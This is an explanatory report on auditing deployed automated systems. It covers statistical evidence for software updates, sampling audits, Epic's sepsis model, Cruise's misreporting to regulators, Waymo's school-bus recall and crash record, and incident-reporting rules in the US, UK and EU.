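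Conservative Bayesian inference can count some of the evidence from an old version toward a new one. Zhao and colleagues start with a car that has driven 69 million clean miles, enough to support the claim, with 90% confidence, that it is as safe as a human driver. They then update the car. If they are certain that the new version is no worse, they need no further testing. If they are 99% confident of this, they need about 19 million more clean miles, and if they are 80% confident, they need about 170 million, far more than the original test. They need the extra miles because only part of their confidence in the old version carries over when they are unsure how the new one compares.

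After conditions change, adding more evidence from before the change can raise confidence only so far. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example in which a vehicle moves to an area where difficult conditions are less common. After 200 clean scenarios in the new area, confidence in its safety is 84%. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old area raises this to only 90%, and further ones add little, because the remaining doubt is about whether the two areas are comparable. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) surveys later extensions that make more use of operation before a change when there is little data after it, but these also need assumptions about the effect of the change.

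### What a small trial is good for

A small trial is very likely to reveal common faults. If ambulance crews give unrecorded fluid to 1 sepsis patient in 20, a trial of 100 patients has a more than 99% chance of including at least one such case. A fault that affects 1 patient in 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing in the same trial. Since the most common faults do the most damage per month, it is worth removing them first, even though this proves nothing about the rare ones.

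Trials are also good for testing procedures, many of which the organisers can try out without waiting for a rare accident or relying on statistics. A hospital can find out within a week whether the night staff know how to switch the software off, and a city can call the car company's hotline and time the reply.

Above all, a trial limits the harm if the product is dangerous. Software that harms 1 patient in 100 would hurt two or three people in a trial of 250, but about 500 in a year if hospitals used it on 50,000 patients. This helps only if the next step is also small. On Bishop and colleagues' figures, a hospital that had 82% confidence in the software before completing 250 cases without harm could justify another 250, with 95% confidence that none of them would go wrong. Justifying another 250 in each of ten hospitals would have required 93% confidence before the trial.

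## Auditing what the product does in use

If a hospital has used its sepsis software on 250 patients without seeing harm, it can justify using it on another 250 only if somebody would have noticed any harm. Staff look for problems during a trial, but once the software is routine on the ward, most of them have other work to do, so the hospital has to arrange for somebody to keep looking.

### Four ways of watching a product

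A deployment audit is a systematic check of what the product did in real use against requirements written beforehand. Monitoring, by contrast, means following a few figures as they come in, such as the share of doses that doctors reject each day. Incident reporting starts when someone notices harm or a near miss and tells the hospital, the developer or a regulator. An investigation is an attempt to establish why a particular event happened.

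Of these, only the audit deliberately examines cases that nobody has complained about. In the invented hospital, the daily share of rejected doses would have looked normal, because the doctors couldn't see the ambulance fluids either. Fluid in the lungs is a known complication of treating sepsis, so staff might not have reported it, and without a report nobody would have investigated. An auditor who started from the requirement "the software takes account of all fluid given in the past 24 hours" would have had to find out where patients get fluid.

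Audits are too slow to catch urgent failures, though. If an update doubles every dose, the hospital needs an alarm within the hour, and the next quarterly audit may be weeks away.

### What an auditor needs

An auditor needs logs that record what the product received, which version was running, what it recommended and what people did next. The company under audit usually keeps these logs, so the auditor must also be able to tell whether anyone has changed them. One method is to give each entry a hash, a short code that a program calculates from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash. Changing a dose recorded last month would change the hash of that entry and every later one. If a hospital keeps the logs and sends the latest hash to its regulator each night, it can't alter earlier entries without creating a mismatch with the regulator's copy. The method would not reveal omissions,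 such as a bag of fluid that nobody recorded.

The auditor also has to count exposure, the number of times a failure could have happened. Ten wrong doses are alarming in 100 recommendations but much less so in 100,000. US regulators require companies to report driverless crashes but not the miles their cars drive. According to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily and other companies don't, so it's impossible to know how often the others' cars crash. The institute is a research body that American insurers fund.

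The next step is a fair comparison between results with and without the product, using the same definition of failure and similar working conditions for both. If a hospital compares this winter's patients, with the software, to last summer's, without it, any difference may be due more to the season than to the software.

Outsiders need access to the data because the company may have overlooked something or prefer not to mention it. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read hundreds of crash descriptions that companies had filed with the US government. Nearly all had redactions, and companies had blacked out some entirely.

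Finally, somebody must have the power to compel a change. If an auditor can only recommend changes, the recommendations can be ignored, just as the regulator in Gujarat might ignore auditors' honest reports. The auditor need not hold this power, but the report should go to a person or authority who does, with a deadline for their response.

### Twenty checks a week

Few organisations can check every output, so an audit usually relies on a sample. Suppose one output in 200 is wrong and a pharmacist checks 20 a week, chosen at random. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.995²⁰, or about 90%, so the pharmacist has about a 10% chance of seeing an error in any week.

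| Outputs checked each week | Chance of seeing an error that week | Weeks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 30 |
| 100 | 39% | 6 |
| 600 | 95% | 1 |

If one output in 200 is wrong, the 3/*n* bound suggests that the pharmacist needs 600 checks to be fairly sure of finding an error, which takes 30 weeks at 20 checks a week. If the software produces 1,000 outputs a week, it will have made about 150 errors by then. If the pharmacist recognises only half of the errors, the search takes about 60 weeks.

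Changes in the error rate are even harder to detect with small samples. If the rate doubles to one in 100, the weekly chance of seeing an error rises from 10% to 18%, and nobody would notice the change for months. The same problem will affect Utah's trial of Doctronic, in which physicians will eventually review only 5–10% of renewals. If there were 1,000 renewals a month and one in 200 contained an error, the physicians would have a 22–39% chance of seeing at least one error each month.

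The pharmacist can find more errors by concentrating on risky outputs. Suppose a simple rule picks out the riskiest tenth of outputs, such as large doses for small patients, and that this tenth contains half the errors. Then one in 40 of these outputs is wrong, and checking 20 of them gives a 40% chance of finding an error. The pharmacist should still check some outputs at random, because the rule reflects what people already expect to go wrong and would not have selected patients who arrived by ambulance.

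### Epic's sepsis model

Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records to many American hospitals, also sold them a model that predicts which patients will develop sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported that the model's area under the curve, a measure of accuracy, ranged from 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than chance. This measure is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who does not.

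*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked Epic's sepsis model against the University of Michigan hospital's own records. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the 38,455 hospital stays examined, and the model's area under the curve was only 0.63. With the alarm set within Epic's recommended range, the model would have flagged 18% of all stays and still missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

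Much of the gap seems to come from timing. When Wong and colleagues also counted scores from the three hours after sepsis began, the result rose to 0.80, close to Epic's figures. By then a doctor has often ordered tests and antibiotics, and the model used such orders as clues. It was partly detecting that doctors already suspected sepsis, and such predictions can be accurate but are of little help to them. The most useful figure in the study is therefore the 183 patients, 7% of the sepsis cases, whom the model flagged and whose doctors had not given antibiotics in time.

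Epic disputed the findings, arguing among other things that hospitals need to adjust the alarm level to their own patients. In October 2022, STAT News reported that Epic had overhauled the model. Epic changed the definition of when sepsis begins, made the model rely less on antibiotic orders, and recommended that each hospital train it on local data before using it. The 2021 figures therefore describe a version that Epic has replaced.

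The study came from one health system and did not measure whether the model harmed anyone, but it shows that a deployer can audit a model alone. The hospital had every score and outcome in its own records, so it knew how often the model was used and how often it failed, and it didn't need the developer's source code. It could not make Epic change the model for anyone else. Publication and press coverage led Epic to do that, and more than a year passed before the overhaul.

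### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the taxi pulled over to the kerb, the fallback for that kind of crash, and dragged the woman about 20 feet underneath it.

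When Cruise met officials the next day, more than 100 of its employees already knew about the dragging, according to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm the company later hired to investigate. In several meetings, staff relied on the full video to show the dragging, but a poor internet connection interrupted it, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise's early written reports to NHTSA also left it out. California's DMV learned of it from another agency. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because it concluded that the company had misrepresented safety information.

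The fines were small for a company of that size:

- $112,500 to California's Public Utilities Commission
- $1.5 million to NHTSA, in a settlement of September 2024
- $500,000 in a deferred prosecution agreement with the US Department of Justice, in which Cruise admitted filing a false report.

Losing its permits harmed Cruise far more. The company stopped driverless service everywhere, its chief executive resigned, and General Motors ended its funding of the robotaxi business in December 2024. In Britain, individuals could also face prison under the rules on misleading the regulator, once those rules are in force.

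The regulators depended on Cruise's account of the crash. If the company had been required to hand over the complete recording and log within a day, without a meeting, it would have had no opportunity to leave something out. NHTSA's settlement partly addressed this by requiring Cruise to report, for at least two years, how many vehicles it ran, how many miles they drove, whether they had a driver, which software updates affected their driving, and which traffic laws they broke. The settlement bound only Cruise, which had misled the regulator, so its competitors could keep the same figures private.

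### Waymo and the school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and stop arm out while children get on or off. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped at such a bus and then drove around it, passing close to children who were getting off. A local television station, WXIA, broadcast video of it, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). NHTSA opened an inquiry on 17 October and listed "Media Reports" as the prompt. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened, because the cars were covering two million miles a week.

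The school district in Austin, Texas, had better evidence. Its letter to NHTSA listed 19 violations since the start of the school year. In one, a car passed the bus while a child who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The NTSB notes that at least some of the district's buses have stop-arm cameras that photograph passing vehicles. The cameras were there to catch human drivers, but they also gave the district a record that Waymo did not control.

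According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo wrote, the company's own monitoring found the first known case, also on 22 September. In October its engineers analysed a rise in such events and found the cause. The cars had a feature meant to keep them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the software could treat a car waiting at a school bus as blocking the bus and direct it to move on. Waymo installed a correction in all its cars between 5 and 17 November, and on 2 December its Safety Board decided on a formal recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles.

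Waymo's count of violations differs from the schools'. The recall report links 12 citations to the fault, whereas Austin knew of 20 incidents by December and Atlanta's schools knew of six, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). Some of the difference may come from violations that never led to a citation. The difference could also mean that the cars had more than one fault in how they responded to school buses, in which case correcting one would not be enough.

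The later incidents support the same conclusion. On 20 November the Austin district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were boarding and leaving buses. The district wrote in its letter, quoted by Government Technology, that the updates were "clearly not working as intended". Waymo refused. The district reported another violation by 1 December, and two more followed on 12 and 14 January 2026. On 12 January, a remote agent wrongly told the car that the bus had no active signals, a different failure from the one Waymo had corrected.

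On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the fix worked. *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo had finished installing the fix. Waymo told Reuters that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March (*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026).

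Eight months without a citation is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because schools close for much of the summer and police can cite a car only if a camera or a witness catches it. The evidence also lacks a count of the stopped school buses the cars met. If the cars passed none illegally, the 3/*n* bound puts the failure rate below about one in 3,300 with 10,000 buses, but only below one in 100 with 300. Waymo's cars record their surroundings, so the company could probably produce this count, and NHTSA should ask for it.

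Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board also considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, which they do often, as five did on 12 January. The comparison helps to judge how urgent the problem is, but the law requires every driver to stop. An audit against that law would count each of Waymo's violations as a failure, regardless of what human drivers did.

### Waymo's crash record

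None of the school-bus violations covered by the recall caused a collision, so they would not appear in Waymo's crash statistics. On its safety page, Waymo compares 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, with human driving in five urban areas. Waymo reports that its cars were in 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone (841 fewer) than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death.

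The result depends heavily on the human benchmark, which Waymo's researchers build in three steps:

1. They take police records of crashes involving passenger vehicles in the same areas, leave out freeways, and divide by the miles that people drove there.
2. They raise the injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police.
3. They give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, because busy streets have more crashes.

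Each step is reasonable, but the second and third both make human drivers look worse. Without the second, the benchmark falls from 3.77 injury crashes per million miles to about 2.56. Waymo's rate is 0.67, so its cars would still have about 74% fewer. The figure for serious injuries includes no such correction, but it rests on only about three Waymo crashes, against 58 expected at the benchmark rate. If the true average were almost nine, Waymo could still have had only three by chance, but even nine would be about 85% fewer than the benchmark. Waymo leaves out crashes for which it could not get a police report before publication, so the true count could be slightly higher.

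Teoh and colleagues, who work at IIHS, used a different method on an earlier period, 2021 to 2024. They removed duplicates from 1,692 federal crash records, which left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that happened off public roads, those in which a human was driving, and some that were not crashes, such as a car struck by a parking gate. Of the remaining 736, they kept those that at least two of the three researchers thought a reasonable person would have reported to the police. This left 159, of which 64 involved Waymo cars with nobody at the wheel. They compared these with ordinary police records and did not adjust for crashes that humans fail to report.

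| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's analysis | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles covered | 271 million | 50 million |
| Waymo cars | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Human drivers | 3.77 | 1.49 |
| Difference | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |

The two methods give crash rates that differ by a factor of about two and a half, but their estimates of the reduction are almost identical. This is good evidence that the result does not come from one convenient adjustment. Teoh and colleagues found 68% fewer crashes overall.

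The two comparisons agree less in individual cities. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. Teoh and colleagues' area includes Oakland and other surroundings, where driving is easier than on the crowded streets that Waymo serves. Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers by Waymo's comparison. By Teoh and colleagues' comparison, they had about 76% fewer injury crashes and only 35% fewer crashes of all kinds.

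Teoh and colleagues are independent of Waymo, but they relied on its mileage data and on crash descriptions that the companies wrote. Two of them also co-wrote a checklist for studies of this kind with Waymo staff. To test their judgment of which crashes were reportable, they checked whether the police had been involved. The police had been involved in 16% of the crashes they considered too minor to report and 68% of those they considered reportable, which suggests that they sorted the crashes sensibly.

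Critics object to comparing Waymo's cars with average human driving. The human average includes drivers who are drunk or looking at their phones, and the average car is older than a Waymo and may lack automatic emergency braking. Some therefore think the figures mainly show the value of good brakes and sensors, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). This is a fair objection to the claim that Waymo's software drives better than a careful person in a new car, but it matters less to pedestrians, who share the road with the current mix of drivers and cars.

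Empty cars also make the injury figures look better. In 31 of Waymo's 64 reportable crashes, nobody was in the Waymo car, so fewer people could be hurt. Teoh and colleagues call this a statistical bias that may still be a real benefit if empty taxis don't add too much traffic.

The record is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile on city streets than human drivers do. It doesn't cover freeways, which both benchmarks exclude and where Waymo has had to restrict its cars. An average over 271 million miles and many software versions also doesn't show that the latest version is as good as the earlier ones. Philip Koopman warns that such totals can serve as publicity that plays down unusual failures. On 3 December 2025, for example, when NHTSA sent Waymo detailed questions about school buses in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the company answered press enquiries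 by citing its overall injury record. That record was accurate but didn't show whether its cars stop for school buses.

### Reporting duties compared

Regulators learn about most failures from the companies, so it matters what they must report and how soon. For British pilot schemes, the Department for Transport attaches reporting duties to each vehicle's special order. The current US crash-reporting order dates from June 2025. In the EU, Article 73 of the AI Act covers the reporting of serious incidents involving high-risk systems.

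| | British driverless pilots | US crash-reporting order | EU AI Act, Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The company running the pilot | Makers and operators of automated vehicles | The developer |
| What they report | Events listed for each pilot, such as collisions and traffic offences | Crashes | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights |
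| Deadline | 24 hours for an initial notice, 30 days for short-term reports, and periodic reports | Five days for the more serious crashes, monthly for others | 15 days, or 10 after a death and 2 for widespread incidents or critical infrastructure |

The most important difference between the US and British rules is which events companies must report. The US order covers only crashes, so it did not require Waymo to report a car that illegally passed a school bus without hitting anyone. A company running a British pilot scheme would probably have to report the same event as a traffic offence. Reports of such violations are useful to a regulator because the violations are common enough to reveal a fault before it kills somebody.

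The US order used to require a report of any physical contact, including very minor scrapes, but now sets a threshold for property damage close to the one for human drivers. Teoh and colleagues welcome this because 78% of the crashes they read were too trivial to compare with police records. The change could also mislead anyone plotting a trend, since the number of reported crashes could fall in mid-2025 without any change in the driving. Waymo (2025) flagged the new rules in the release notes for its data.

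Companies can report incidents sooner than they must. When a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026, causing minor injuries, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later, according to NHTSA (2026).

Article 73 of the AI Act helps preserve evidence after a serious incident. The developer must investigate, but it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the causes until it has told the authorities. Article 72 requires the developer to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its life, including data from deployers. This comes close to a deployment audit, except that the developer does it alone.

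Both articles apply only to high-risk systems, so they will probably have little effect until the postponed rules for those systems start in December 2027 and August 2028. Medical devices will mostly remain under their own reporting law, which has similar deadlines. The developer of the sepsis software would have up to 15 days to report a serious incident, or 10 if a patient died. But someone must first recognise that the software contributed, and a hospital that attributes the harm to sepsis alone will not report it.

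None of these deadlines makes companies report how many miles their cars drive. The Department for Transport sets the conditions for each pilot and could ask for mileage. Teoh and colleagues want US companies to report miles by month and place, and to state whether anyone was supervising the car. IIHS's president, David Harkey, supports their conclusion that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on a limited scale, but thinks the present system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. Three researchers took a long time to read the descriptions of 736 crashes, and Infobae puts Waymo's federally reported crashes at 797 in six months.

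### What should reopen an approval

An approval covers a particular version in particular conditions, and an audit may show that one of them has changed. If every small change required a new approval, developers would put off useful repairs. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a compromise for medical devices, the "predetermined change control plan", which Congress authorised in 2022. The developer submits the plan along with the device, in three parts:

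- a description of the changes it expects to make
- a protocol for making them, including the data for retraining, the tests, the pass marks and how users will receive the update
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the developer can make the changes it covers without asking again. A change outside the plan generally needs a new submission if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

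For the sepsis software, the plan might allow the developer to retrain the model each year on recent adult patients, provided that the new version recommends dangerous doses no more often than before in a fixed set of test cases. Extending the software to children would need a new approval. Like a good stage gate, the plan makes the developer commit to pass marks before it knows the results, and this is its main strength. Its weakness is that the developer runs the tests and judges whether a change fits the plan. An outside assessor could rerun the tests for a sample of updates.

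The school-bus fault shows how hard it is to predict what a software change will affect. An existing feature that made the cars move on became dangerous when Waymo changed a different part of the software, which predicts how other road users will behave. Retesting only the changed part could easily have missed this. A change control plan for a car should therefore require every release to pass the same set of scenarios, including stopped school buses, however small the change looks.

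British pilot schemes for self-driving cars have a similar rule, but without the plan. The company must tell the Vehicle Certification Agency about certain hardware and software changes before making them, and the agency decides case by case which changes this covers. The agency can also ask for periodic lists of lesser changes. A company that breaks these conditions can lose its permission to run the cars.

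A product's approval should be reviewed again when it moves to a new setting, even if the software is identical. Epic's model is the clearest warning, since hospitals relied on accuracy figures that did not hold in Michigan. If each hospital first ran the product without showing doctors its output, it could check such figures before any doctor relied on them.

Drift, meaning gradual change in the patients, the staff or the way they keep records, is harder to notice than a deliberate change because nobody decides on it. A hospital can set limits in advance that trigger an audit. Suppose doctors normally reject 8% of 500 recommendations a week, or 40. If the cases are independent, chance alone would rarely push the number above 58, three standard deviations higher. A week with 60 rejections should therefore lead to an audit. So should a week with 20, since the doctors may have stopped checking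 the recommendations.

Repeated incidents are the strongest reason to reopen an approval, because they are evidence against the developer's explanation as well as the product. After a single failure, a regulator can reasonably let the developer diagnose and correct the fault. If the same hazard returns after the remedy, the diagnosis was wrong or incomplete, and the developer should have to show an outsider why its next diagnosis is better. Until then, the developer should keep the product away from the hazard. In Austin, Waymo would have had to grant the school district's request after the first violation that followed the November update, and would have lost a few hours of service on school days. Instead its cars kept running, and NHTSA opened its inquiry into the remedy almost a year after Waymo had finished installing it.
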